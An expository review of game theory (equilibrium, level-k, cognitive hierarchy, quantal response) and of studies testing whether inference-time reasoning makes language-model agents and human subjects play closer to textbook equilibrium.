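# Does Stronger Reasoning Make Language Model Agents Play Like Textbook Strategic Optimizers?

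## Games, equilibrium and reasoning at inference time

Game theory studies decisions in which each person's result also depends on what others choose. Economists apply it to auctions, pricing, bargaining and much else, and most of those applications assume a textbook strategic optimizer, a player who maximizes its own payoff, best-responds without error, and expects the others to do the same. This player is an idealization, and people depart from it in fairly regular ways.

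Language models now make some of these decisions on people's behalf. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a model plus a harness, the code around the model that writes its prompts, calls its tools and loops until the task is finished. Many of the models inside these agents reason at length before they answer. This extra reasoning might bring them closer to the textbook player, who is mostly a good calculator. Whether it does depends on which of that player's traits is being tested and on how the study varied the reasoning.

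### The prisoner's dilemma

A game consists of players, a list of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each cooperate or defect, at the same moment and without talking. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a study built on 38 games, uses the standard payoffs from experimental economics:

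| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each cell gives your payoff, then the other player's. A best response is the action that earns a player the most, given what they believe the others will do. Defecting earns you more than cooperating whether the other player cooperates (5 versus 3) or defects (1 versus 0). This makes it a dominant action, meaning it is the best response whatever the others do.

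A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0, but mutual cooperation is not, because a player who switches to defecting goes from 3 to 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs to conclude that it should defect. It will therefore defect even if it is wrong about the other player or has no opinion about them.

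### Games that call for randomizing

Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies, which pick one action with certainty. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. An opponent who can predict a player's choice will beat that player. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), the player should therefore make its choice unpredictable even to itself. This requires a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action.

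Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, put six language models through a lopsided version of the game that the economists Goeree and Holt had earlier tried on people. Row wants to match, Column wants to mismatch, and a multiplier k raises one of Row's prizes. In units of the base prize the payoffs are:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
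| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects a payoff of p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p from Left and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from Right. If either were larger, Column would play it and Row could exploit that, so in equilibrium the two are equal and p = 1/2. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects kq + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom, and these are equal when q = 1/k.

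Counterintuitively, raising Row's own prize, k, changes Column's equilibrium mix but leaves Row's at one half. When k was 8, 96 percent of Goeree and Holt's human subjects in the Row role chose Top, compared with the half that equilibrium predicts.

### What the textbook player has to get right

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, give conditions under which players choose an equilibrium. In the simplest case, it is enough for each player to be rational, know its own payoffs and know what the others are choosing. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, similarly divide the requirements for equilibrium into rational choice and correct beliefs about others. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Players can also reach an equilibrium by accident, so an equilibrium action is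 weak evidence about the player who took it.

That is a reason to take the optimizer apart. An agent can have or lack each of these separately:

- Goals: it maximizes its own payoff and gives no weight to fairness or to what the other player earns.
- Computation: given its beliefs, it works out the best response correctly.
- Beliefs: it predicts correctly what the others will do.
- Freedom from noise: it carries out the strategy it worked out, every time. Deliberate randomizing in matching pennies does not count as noise, because there the randomness is the strategy.
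- Foresight: where moves follow one another, it solves the game from the last move back to the first, which game theorists call backward induction.

A one-shot prisoner's dilemma tests a player's goal and a little computation, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does and there are no later rounds to plan for. By contrast, in the guessing game, players pick a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium is 0, but reaching it by reasoning takes many steps about what others think that others will pick. Each step rules out numbers that no sensible player would choose given the step before. The handbook chapter *Epistemic game theory* cites the formal result behind this, which is that common belief in rationality is equivalent to repeated deletion of dominated strategies. Crawford and colleagues note that people who think only a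 step or two ahead often make equilibrium choices in simple games and depart from them in complex ones. Defection in the dilemma therefore doesn't show how deeply a model reasons about strategy.

Cooperation is ambiguous too, because an agent that reasons correctly may cooperate if it has a goal other than maximizing its own points. If an agent values the other player's points as much as its own, it counts a total of 6 for cooperating with a cooperator and 5 for defecting. Against a defector, it counts 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Cooperation is therefore dominant for this agent.

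In experiments, people often form beliefs about what others will do but fail to best respond to them. In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, Alempaki and colleagues asked subjects what they expected others to do and found that only just over half of their choices were best responses to those expectations. Allowing for concern about other players' payoffs raised the share only a little, which suggests that much of the failure comes from errors in computation or noise.

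In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, defected in almost every round of a one-shot dilemma, which is the textbook choice. Both models also played rock-paper-scissors against bots that follow simple rules. They beat one bot, o1 by 24 points and R1 by about 15, but lost to another, o1 by 8 and R1 by about 53. A model can work out the answer to the dilemma from the payoffs alone, but it needs a correct belief about the opponent to beat the bots.

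Foster found a gap between working out a strategy and carrying it out. He read 68 of the models' written replies. In all 16 from Gemma 4, all 12 from Qwen3.8 and all 20 from Claude Haiku 5.5 playing Column, the model computed the equilibrium mix but then gave reasons for picking a single action. In one reply, Gemma described its equilibrium play as flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

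In one isolated decision, this is arguably not a mistake, because both actions earn the same on average if the opponent really does mix in equilibrium proportions. Aumann and Brandenburger also work with a view of mixed strategies in which each player takes a definite action without randomizing, and the probabilities describe the other players' uncertainty about that action. But anyone who has queried a language model before can be fairly sure what it will choose. At k = 4 and k = 8, Gemma 4 with reasoning chose Top in all 40 replies to 65 of the 72 versions of the Row prompt. An opponent who has seen these replies can earn more by playing Right.

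A separate task confirms that the models struggle to randomize even without an opponent or prizes. Foster told them to choose between two letters with given probabilities. Reasoning made the choices less random. Qwen3.8's average error across nine target probabilities rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points when it reasoned first, because it always chose the more likely letter when the probabilities differed. With a random number tool, the error fell to 1.4 points.

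### When equilibrium play is the wrong thing to want

An equilibrium strategy is a best response to opponents who also play the equilibrium. Against other opponents, another strategy may do better. In the lopsided pennies game at k = 8, a Column player who follows the equilibrium plays Left one time in eight. Against a Row player who chooses Top 96 percent of the time, as the human subjects did, that strategy earns about 1.85 base prizes a round, while always playing Right would earn 1.96. Foster's reasoning models chose Top at k = 8 in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies, so a Column model that never plays Left is far from equilibrium but plays the best response to the Row players in the same experiment. It may not do so for the right reason, since the Column replies that chose Right cited its larger weight in the equilibrium and not any forecast that Row would overplay Top.

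The choice of opponent also affects what a test can detect. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), ten models played against the computed equilibrium in 27 games. One model played as well as the equilibrium, as far as the study could measure. No model randomized its moves the way the equilibrium does, but this reduced their payoffs only slightly in those games. Because the opponent's strategy was fixed, it could not adapt to exploit predictable play. Exposing that weakness would require an opponent that learns.

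Equilibrium play also isn't always good for the players as a group. In the prisoner's dilemma, two textbook optimizers get 1 each, while two players who both ignore the argument for defecting get 3 each. Better reasoning doesn't fix this, and may not even help the player who has it. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025), a theoretical paper, shows that a wider range of reasoning leads to better outcomes for an agent deciding alone. With two players, this is no longer guaranteed, because the other player responds.

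### Reasoning before the answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model that has to reply with a single letter makes its choice without any written working. If it writes first, its answer can draw on that text, which might compare payoffs or guess what the opponent will do. Inference-time reasoning is the text a model generates to work through a problem before answering.

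There are several ways to get a language model to reason at inference time. The oldest is chain-of-thought prompting, where the user asks the model to think step by step. Developers train reasoning models to produce long working without this request, either by default or when a setting is turned on. Many of these models also have an adjustable reasoning effort, which controls how long they think. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" to "max", though the available levels depend on the model, and Anthropic has a similar control for how many tokens Claude uses in a response.

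### Three ways to vary reasoning, and what else they vary

Studies of strategic play use all of these, and they do not measure the same thing.

Prompting a model to write out its steps takes little effort and works on any model. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) used this method when comparing models' payoff predictions for 121 games, with one prompt that asked directly about outcomes and another that permitted a chain of thought. This is a reasonable test of the effect of reasoning in older models, although the change in wording can itself shift answers. The comparison is less reliable with current models. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), which deals with mathematics problems, reports that reasoning models write out their steps without being asked, and that telling them to do so may interfere with how they normally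 work. A model given the direct prompt may therefore reason anyway, and the chain-of-thought prompt may make its reasoning worse than usual.

Switching reasoning on and off within one model, or changing its effort setting, comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning because the weights stay the same. Foster switched reasoning on and off in three open-weight models. Playing as Row with a $100 prize and k = 8, Qwen3.8 chose Top 67 percent of the time when it answered immediately. With reasoning, it chose Top at least 95 percent of the time across prizes, so in this case reasoning moved play further from the equilibrium frequency of 50 percent. However, the prompt also differed between the two conditions, telling the model to reply with only a letter in one and to think step by step in the other. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) instead varied the effort setting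 on o3 and GPT-5, and found that their judgments of some simpler games were fairly stable across amounts of reasoning.

A model's reasoning setting may not show whether it reasoned. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, reports that models frequently reason even when told to go straight to the answer. Conversely, Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking* says that Claude at low effort skips thinking for simple tasks, which may well include a game with two actions. The guide also warns that thinking per request tends to shrink as a conversation grows, so a late change in play in a game of many rounds could partly reflect less thought. Defaults also differ between models. GPT-5.1 does no reasoning unless the user raises the setting, while earlier models default to medium, according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*. A study that ran "a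 reasoning model" on default settings may therefore have tested one that did not reason. Thinking is always on in some models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so studies of them can only compare more thinking with less.

A small effect in this design also needs careful interpretation. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) used a prompt to make reasoning models skip their thinking and found that, given several attempts per problem, they could match or beat their performance with thinking. Some of what reasoning training teaches is evidently stored in the weights and remains when thinking is turned off.

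Comparisons between older non-reasoning models and newer reasoning models show the largest differences in behavior, but the cause of those differences is the least clear. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o with Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. In the harmony game, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma except that cooperating is the dominant action, the older models cooperated around 60 percent of the time and the newer ones always did. The researchers acknowledge that the newer models also differ in training data, size, safety tuning and training on human feedback. The procedure differed too. The researchers required the newer models to explain every decision, but didn't ask the older ones for explanations in the main runs because explaining can change behavior.

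De Melo and colleagues then cut the newer models' thinking budgets, and these models still beat the older generation in the harmony game. This suggests that training is at least part of the cause. They call for an experiment that tests one fixed model across a graded range of reasoning budgets. Their own comparison is still useful in practice because it shows how an agent's behavior may change when its owner switches to a newer model, but it cannot show that reasoning caused the change.

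## Level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal response

Economists have three standard ways to describe players who fall short of the textbook optimizer. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models assume that players calculate correctly but think only a limited number of steps ahead, so their beliefs about others can be wrong. Quantal response models assume that players predict each other correctly but make mistakes when they choose. Each model has a parameter that researchers can estimate from a set of choices. Increases in these parameters represent different changes in play, and some do not lead toward equilibrium.

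### Level-k and the guessing game

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) proves that the guessing game, where the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins, has no equilibrium other than everyone naming 0. If any players name positive numbers, two-thirds of the average is below the highest number named, so a player who named that number could improve their chances by going lower.

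Step-by-step elimination also leads to 0. It first eliminates every number above 66.7, since the average cannot exceed 100, then those above 44.4, then those above 29.6, and so on. Nagel's model of how people think starts from 50 instead of 100. A player who doesn't think about the others names 50, because it is the average of random numbers or the obvious middle. A player who thinks n steps names 50 × (2/3)^n.

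This is a level-k model. Level 0 does not reason about others, and every higher level best-responds to the belief that all the others are exactly one level below:

a(k) = best response to a(k − 1), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Level 1 names 33.3, level 2 names 22.2 and level 3 names 14.8. The numbers tend to 0 but no finite level reaches it.

These figures leave out the effect of a player's own number on the average. With 15 players, the exact best reply to 14 others who average 50 is 32.6. Nagel saw no sign that people make this correction, and it matters little in a group of that size. But with two players, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so 0 is the best choice whatever the other player does. A player needs only one step of reasoning to see this, so choosing 0 in the two-player version is weak evidence of deep reasoning.

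The level-k idea goes back to Nagel and to *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (Stahl and Wilson, 1994). *On Players Models of Other Players* (Stahl and Wilson, 1995) sorts people playing games with three actions per player into types, according to how they model other people and how well they find the best choice given that model. Some types think a limited number of steps. *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) notes that Stahl and Wilson also allowed for an equilibrium type and a "worldly" type, who best-responds to what people actually do.

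A player's level depends on both its reasoning ability and its beliefs about the other players, and we can't tell from a number alone which of the two explains the choice. Someone who names 33.3 may be unable to think a second step, or may be able to think ten steps but expect the others to choose at random.

### The 11–20 game

The guessing game also measures levels rather imprecisely. Players rarely choose exactly 33.3 or 22.2, so Nagel had to count choices within intervals around each step. A choice of 20 could be approximate level-2 play or the result of four rounds of elimination starting at 100, which gives 19.8.

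*The 11-20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) presents a game in which the steps of reasoning are easier to see. Each of two players requests a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more.

The natural starting point is 20, the largest sum available without thinking about the other player. The best response to 20 is 19, which earns 39. The best response to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11 at level 9. Each step requires only subtracting one, so arithmetic is unlikely to stop a player. The answers also don't depend much on what level 0 does. If level 0 picks at random, any request from 11 to 19 has a one in ten chance of the bonus, worth 2 shekels on average. Requesting 19 then earns 21 on average, more than any other number, so level 1 still chooses it.

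Not every game separates levels like this. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) formally states that a game can identify depth up to level K only if levels 0 to K all choose different actions. It shows that a bargaining game from earlier tests of language models can fail this condition. Suppose two players claim items from a pool of ten and get nothing if their claims add up to more than ten. If level 0 claims seven items, level 1 claims the remaining three and level 2 claims seven again, so a claim of seven could come from a player who thinks two steps or from one who doesn't think at all.

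The original 11–20 game meets the condition through level 9. At level 10 the sequence returns to 20, the best response to 11, because no player can undercut 11. Zhang and Sarkar built a variant in which requests rise at some of the first ten levels and fall at others. Five players sit in a ring and get bonuses for requesting exactly 3 less than one neighbor or exactly 7 more than the other. The levels, starting from 0, request 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model that subtracts 3 at every step will go wrong at level 4, where the correct request is 18.

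### Cognitive hierarchy

Level-k players hold an odd belief, which is that everyone else is at precisely the same depth. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replace it with a mix. A player who thinks k steps knows that the others differ in depth and has the right proportions for everyone who thinks less, but ignores the possibility that anyone thinks as much or more. If f(h) is the true share of players who think h steps, a k-step player believes this share to be

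g(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)], for h below k,

and then best-responds to that mix. Camerer and colleagues take f from the Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−tau) × tau^k / k!

Tau is the average number of steps in the population. The share of players who think k steps is tau/k times the share who think k-1 steps. This ratio falls as k rises, which fits the idea that each further step puts more strain on working memory. With tau = 1.5, a typical value for people, 22 percent of players think zero steps, 33 percent one, 25 percent two, 13 percent three, and about 7 percent more than three.

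In the guessing game, a one-step player expects only random players, so it names 33.3 as before. A two-step player expects 40 percent of the others to be random, with an average of 50, and 60 percent to name 33.3. It therefore expects an overall average of 40 and names 26.7. A three-step player expects 28 percent to be random, 41 percent to name 33.3 and 31 percent to name 26.7. It therefore expects an average of 35.9 and names 23.9.

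| Steps of thinking | Level-k | Cognitive hierarchy, tau = 1.5 | Cognitive hierarchy, tau = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 20.6 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 22.5 | 17.0 |
| Limit | 0 | 22.3 | 15.9 |

In the tau = 1.5 column, the deeper players' choices stay well above zero because these players still expect many shallow opponents. Going from four steps to five adds only a small group of fairly deep thinkers to a player's beliefs about the population, and the large groups at zero, one and two steps remain. As k grows, those beliefs approach the true proportions, and the player's choice approaches 22.3, the winning number, which is two-thirds of the true average of 33.5. A player who chose 0 would do worse than one who had thought a single step and chosen 33.3.

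Level-k players can become less accurate when they reason more deeply. If everyone in the same mix of depths chooses by the level-k rule, the average is 30.3 and the winning number is 20.2. Level 2 players come closest, with 22.2. Level 5 players choose 6.6, which is further from the winning number than the level 1 choice.

The difference also shows up in a market entry game that Camerer and colleagues use. A market has room for a fraction d of the potential entrants. Entering pays 1 if no more than this fraction enters and 0 if more do, while staying out pays 0.5. In equilibrium, the fraction that enters is about d. A level-1 player expects half of the others to enter, so it enters only if d is above 0.5. A level-2 player expects everyone else to do that and does the opposite, and each higher level reverses the one below it. In the cognitive hierarchy with tau = 1.5, two-step players enter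 when d is between 0.2 and 0.5 or above 0.8, because the shallower players leave room in those ranges. Total entry then rises fairly smoothly with d, and the population looks close to equilibrium even though no player reasoned their way to it.

The mix makes it harder to infer a player's level from their choice. In the 11–20 game with tau = 1.5, two-step and three-step players both request 18. The three-step player expects 26.8 shekels from 18 and 23.8 from 17, because so many of the others request 19. The game separates levels cleanly only if players follow the level-k rule.

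Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026), in *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning*, combine level-k and the cognitive hierarchy in one formula. Their k-step player weights each lower type h by p^(k − h) × f(h), where p runs from 0 to 1. Setting p = 1 gives the cognitive hierarchy. As p approaches 0, all the weight moves to the type just below the player's own, which gives level-k. The formula is meant for feeds and leaderboards that mostly show people opponents close to their own depth. With tau = 1.5 and p = 0.5, a three-step player names 20.6, between the 23.9 of the hierarchy and the 14.8 of level-k. It would name the same number in an ordinary hierarchy with tau = 3, so changing what a player sees of its opponents can look like a change in how deeply the population thinks.

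### Quantal response

Both of these models assume that players who think at all best-respond without error. Quantal response drops that assumption. If action 1 is expected to earn x more than action 2, the logit rule, which is the usual form, gives

probability of action 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−lambda × x)).

With a payoff gap of 1, a player chooses the better action 73 percent of the time when lambda is 1 and 95 percent of the time when lambda is 3. The size of the gap matters as much as lambda does. When lambda is 3 but the gap is 0.1, the player chooses the better action only 57 percent of the time. Players are therefore less likely to make a mistake the more it would lower their payoff. For the same reason, a value of lambda means little without the units of the payoffs.

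With more than two actions, each action's probability is proportional to e^(lambda × its expected payoff). Listing the same action twice therefore raises its predicted total probability. If two actions' expected payoffs differ by 1 and lambda = 1, offering the worse action under two names cuts the better action's predicted share from 73 to 58 percent. Rogers and colleagues tested this in a version of matching pennies with duplicated actions, and the model overestimated how often people chose the duplicates.

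So far this describes one player with given beliefs. In a game, the expected payoffs depend on the other player's choices, which are noisy too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, define a quantal response equilibrium as a fixed point, where each player's choice probabilities are a noisy response to the choice probabilities of the others.

The lopsided matching pennies game from the previous section shows how it works. Row wants to match and has a prize of 8 for Top against Left. If Row plays Top with probability p and Column plays Left with probability q, Top earns Row 8q − 1 more than Bottom, and Left earns Column 1 − 2p more than Right. The equilibrium is the pair that solves both equations at once:

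p = 1 / (1 + e^(−lambda × (8q − 1)))

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−lambda × (1 − 2p)))

| lambda | Row plays Top | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 34% |
| 3 | 76% | 17% |
| Infinity | 50% | 12.5% |

At lambda = 0, players ignore payoffs and choose at random. As lambda goes to infinity, mistakes disappear and play approaches a Nash equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey show that in almost all games with several Nash equilibria, the logit version selects just one in this limit. At intermediate values of lambda, the large payoff attracts Row to Top, and Column, who also makes mistakes, does not punish this enough to stop it.

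People depart from equilibrium in this direction, but no value of lambda raises Row's probability of choosing Top much above 85 percent, and Goeree and Holt's subjects chose it 96 percent of the time. A cognitive hierarchy with tau = 1.5 gets closer, at 89 percent, because every Row player above level 0 chooses Top.

As lambda increases, Row's frequency of Top rises from one half and then falls back to one half. A Row player who chooses Top half of the time could therefore be a perfect optimizer in equilibrium or someone who ignores the payoffs and chooses at random. Column's choices distinguish the two cases, and so would changing the prize.

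Researchers have disagreed about how much the model rules out. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that in its most general form it can fit any behavior in any game. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) reply in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that this result requires errors that systematically favor some actions over others. If the errors for different actions are independent and follow the same distribution, as nearly all applications assume, a better action is always more likely to be chosen than a worse one.

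In some games that still isn't much of a restriction. Goeree and colleagues acknowledge that in the prisoner's dilemma the model can explain any rate of cooperation below one half. With the payoffs in the previous section, players in the model cooperate 23 percent of the time at lambda = 1 and 4 percent at lambda = 3. None of this cooperation reflects generosity, because they care only about their own points. An agent that cooperates out of concern for the other player would appear to have a low lambda.

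### Limited depth with noise

A real player may think only a step or two ahead and also make mistakes, so several models combine limited reasoning with error. The simplest adds an error rate to level-k. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025), which fitted its models to the choices of six language models, assumes that a player takes the best response with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the remaining actions at random, so a serious mistake is as likely as a minor one.

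A quantal cognitive hierarchy replaces best responses with the logit rule. A k-step player calculates each action's expected payoff against the lower types, as in the ordinary hierarchy, and then chooses with probabilities proportional to e^(lambda × expected payoff). Depth and noise have separate parameters, so a player can reason through few steps but respond precisely to expected payoffs, or reason through many and respond noisily.

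Zhang and Sarkar use a level-k variant of this rule to generate past moves for the opponents in their experiments. They rescale payoffs to a range from 0 to 1 and set lambda to 1, 3 or 10. If their rule is applied to the original 11–20 game, a level-1 player facing a request of 20 chooses 19 about 21 percent of the time at lambda = 1, 58 percent at lambda = 3 and 99.7 percent at lambda = 10. At lambda = 1, the player's moves are so close to random that an observer would need to see many of them to tell that it is thinking one step ahead.

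In truncated quantal response equilibrium, which Rogers and colleagues developed, players differ in their lambda. Each player knows the true distribution of lambda up to some limit and assumes no one is more precise than that. In the version closest to the cognitive hierarchy, a level-k player has lambda = γ × k and is aware only of the levels below its own. With γ = 1 and a payoff gap of 1, level 1 chooses the better action 73 percent of the time, level 2 88 percent and level 3 95 percent. As γ goes to infinity, everyone above level 0 stops making mistakes, and if the levels follow a Poisson distribution, the model becomes the cognitive hierarchy of Camerer and colleagues. If instead all players have the same lambda and know it, the result is ordinary quantal response equilibrium.

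The combined models differ in whether an agent's precision can improve on its own. In the quantal cognitive hierarchy, an agent can become more precise without thinking further ahead. In this version of truncated quantal response, more precise players also have better beliefs, so the model cannot represent an agent that calculates perfectly but has crude beliefs about its opponent.

### Three meanings of "closer to equilibrium"

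In the level-k model, a higher k brings play closer to equilibrium only in some games. In the guessing game, each step brings the number nearer to the equilibrium of 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, a level-1 player already defects, so further steps change nothing. In the 11–20 game, more steps never lead to equilibrium, because a level-k player always picks a single number, going back to 20 after 11, while equilibrium requires randomizing. In equilibrium, players request 20 with probability 5 percent, 19 with 10 percent, 18 with 15 percent, 17 with 20 percent, and 16 and 15 with 25 percent each. Each of these requests then earns 20 shekels on average.

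In the cognitive hierarchy, raising the parameter tau makes the population think more steps and also makes each player expect more steps from the others. Raising tau from 1.5 to 3 in the guessing game lowers the average guess from 33.5 to about 24. If an individual thinks more steps while the population stays at tau = 1.5, that individual's guess falls only to 22.3. So if reasoning makes an agent think more steps and it correctly believes that its opponents still think only a few, it should move toward the best response to them and stop well short of the equilibrium.

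In quantal response, moving closer to the textbook optimizer means having a higher lambda, so the player responds more sharply to differences in payoff. Its beliefs are correct at every value of lambda. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising lambda removes cooperation that comes from mistakes. In the lopsided pennies game, raising lambda from 0 to 1 moves Row further from its equilibrium frequency, and higher values then bring it back.

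Raising tau is guaranteed to lead to equilibrium only in certain games. Camerer and colleagues show that it does so when players can find the equilibrium by deleting dominated actions a finite number of times, and say that it does not do so in general. A game that Rogers and colleagues adapted from Stahl and Wilson shows how tau and lambda can pull apart. Both players have the same three actions, and the cells give your own payoff:

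| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| You play A | 11 | 59 | 51 |
| You play B | 91 | 27 | 51 |
| You play C | 51 | 43 | 53 |

If both players choose C, a player who switches alone gets 51 instead of 53. But level-k reasoning never reaches C. It starts from a random opponent, against whom B is the best choice. The best response to B is A, and the best response to A is B, so each further step of reasoning switches between the two.

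In the cognitive hierarchy model, a population with tau = 0 plays at random and so chooses C a third of the time. With tau = 1.5 this falls to 7 percent, and a third of the population plays A even though B would earn them more, so the result is not an equilibrium. With tau = 3 only 2 percent choose C, and the rest split between A and B in proportions close to a different equilibrium, in which nobody plays C. In the quantal response model, raising lambda makes C more common. The predicted share is 64 percent at lambda = 1.05, the value that best fits Rogers and colleagues' subjects, and it approaches 100 percent as lambda increases further. The subjects chose C 63 percent of the time, and the cognitive hierarchy model fits them best with tau = 0, which treats their choices as random.

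Many games have more than one equilibrium, and moving closer to one of them isn't always an improvement. In the stag hunt, the safe action pays a fixed amount, say 0.4, and the risky action pays 1 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise. Everyone playing risky is an equilibrium, and so is everyone playing safe. With two players, a one-step thinker expects the other to take the risk with a 50 percent chance, so it takes the risk. With three players, it expects both others to take the risk with only a 25 percent chance, so it plays safe. All deeper players make the same choice as the one-step thinker, because that choice is an equilibrium action. Raising tau therefore brings both groups closer to equilibrium, but the three players end up with 0.4 each when they could have earned 1.

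## How people play these games

In experiments, most people playing a strategic game for the first time reason one to three steps ahead. They also respond to payoffs that should not affect their choices in equilibrium. Thinking more brings some people closer to equilibrium, but many others can identify the equilibrium and choose not to play it because they don't expect their opponents to play it.

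### Guessing games in class and in newspapers

Nagel ran the guessing game in classrooms with groups of 15 to 18 students and a prize of 20 Deutschmarks, about $13. First-round choices averaged 36.7 when the target was two-thirds of the average and 27.1 in other groups where the target was half the average, so students were not just picking numbers at random. Nobody in either version chose 0. Almost half of the choices were close to the one-step or two-step answer, and at most 10 percent were at three or more steps. With a target of two-thirds, the best choice was about 25, and roughly a quarter of the students were close to it.

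*Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports an average guess of 36.6 among 72 students in Virginia.

Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999), in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, compare the classroom results with three contests that newspapers and a magazine ran for their readers. Two contests offered cash prizes, of $600 and $800, and the *Financial Times* contest offered two business-class air tickets.

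| | Players | Time to decide | Average | Two-thirds of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students, first round | 67 | 5 minutes | 36.7 | 24.5 |
| *Financial Times* (UK) | 1,476 | 13 days | 18.9 | 12.6 |
| *Expansión* (Spain) | 3,696 | 1 week | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* (Germany) | 2,728 | 2 weeks | 22.1 | 14.7 |

The readers' choices had peaks near 33 and 22, as the students' did, and another at the equilibrium, which about 13 percent of readers chose. Among the readers who sent in comments, Nagel and colleagues found nobody who had stopped at exactly four steps. Those who got past the second or third step continued to the equilibrium.

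It's hard to say why readers chose lower numbers than students. The readers had more time and larger prizes, but they had also volunteered and could ask friends for advice. The *Financial Times* rules included an example in which 20 won, which may have lowered the average in that contest.

Camerer and colleagues fitted their cognitive hierarchy model to 24 guessing-game data sets and got a median tau of 1.61. Across nearly 100 games of several kinds, values between 1 and 2 explain the results. Fitting the newspaper averages would require a tau of about 3 or more, so the usual figure of 1.5 applies to typical laboratory subjects but not to everyone.

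### Three steps in the 11–20 game

Economics students at Tel Aviv University also stopped early in the 11–20 game, where the arithmetic is trivial. Arad and Rubinstein gave 108 of them the original game and tried two variants on other students. In the cycle version, a player who requests 20 also wins the bonus if the other player requests 11. In the costless version, any request below 20 pays a flat 17 shekels plus any bonus, so going further below 20 costs nothing more.

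| Choice | Equilibrium, original game | Original game | Cycle version | Costless version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (level 0) | 5% | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| 19 (level 1) | 10% | 12% | 47% | 40% |
| 18 (level 2) | 15% | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 17 (level 3) | 20% | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| 11 to 16 | 50% | 20% | 7% | 16% |

When the students explained their choices afterwards, almost all who chose 17, 18 or 19 described undercutting step by step, while those who chose lower numbers often called them guesses. Only one student described four steps. The results of the costless version rule out the idea that people stop at 17 to avoid giving up too much certain money.

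### When a player's own prize changes

In the lopsided pennies game, Row plays Top half the time in equilibrium, whatever Row's own prize is. Goeree and Holt tested this in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* by changing only what Row earns when Row plays Top and Column plays Left. Fifty students played each version once.

| Row's prize | Row plays Top | Equilibrium | Column plays Left | Equilibrium |
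|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 48% | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| $3.20 | 96% | 50% | 16% | 12.5% |
| $0.44 | 8% | 50% | 80% | 91% |

Row's choices shifted almost as far as they could toward the option Row's own payoff favored. Most Row players therefore chose the best response to how Column actually played, even though their choices were far from equilibrium. With the $3.20 prize, Top earned Row an average of 85 cents against the actual Column players, and Bottom earned 74. With the $0.44 prize, Bottom earned 48 cents and Top earned 43.

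Column players made the costlier errors. Almost every Row player chose Top, so a Column player earned 78 cents from Right and 42 from Left, but 16 percent of Column players still chose Left. Those errors made Top worthwhile for Row players, as in the quantal response model.

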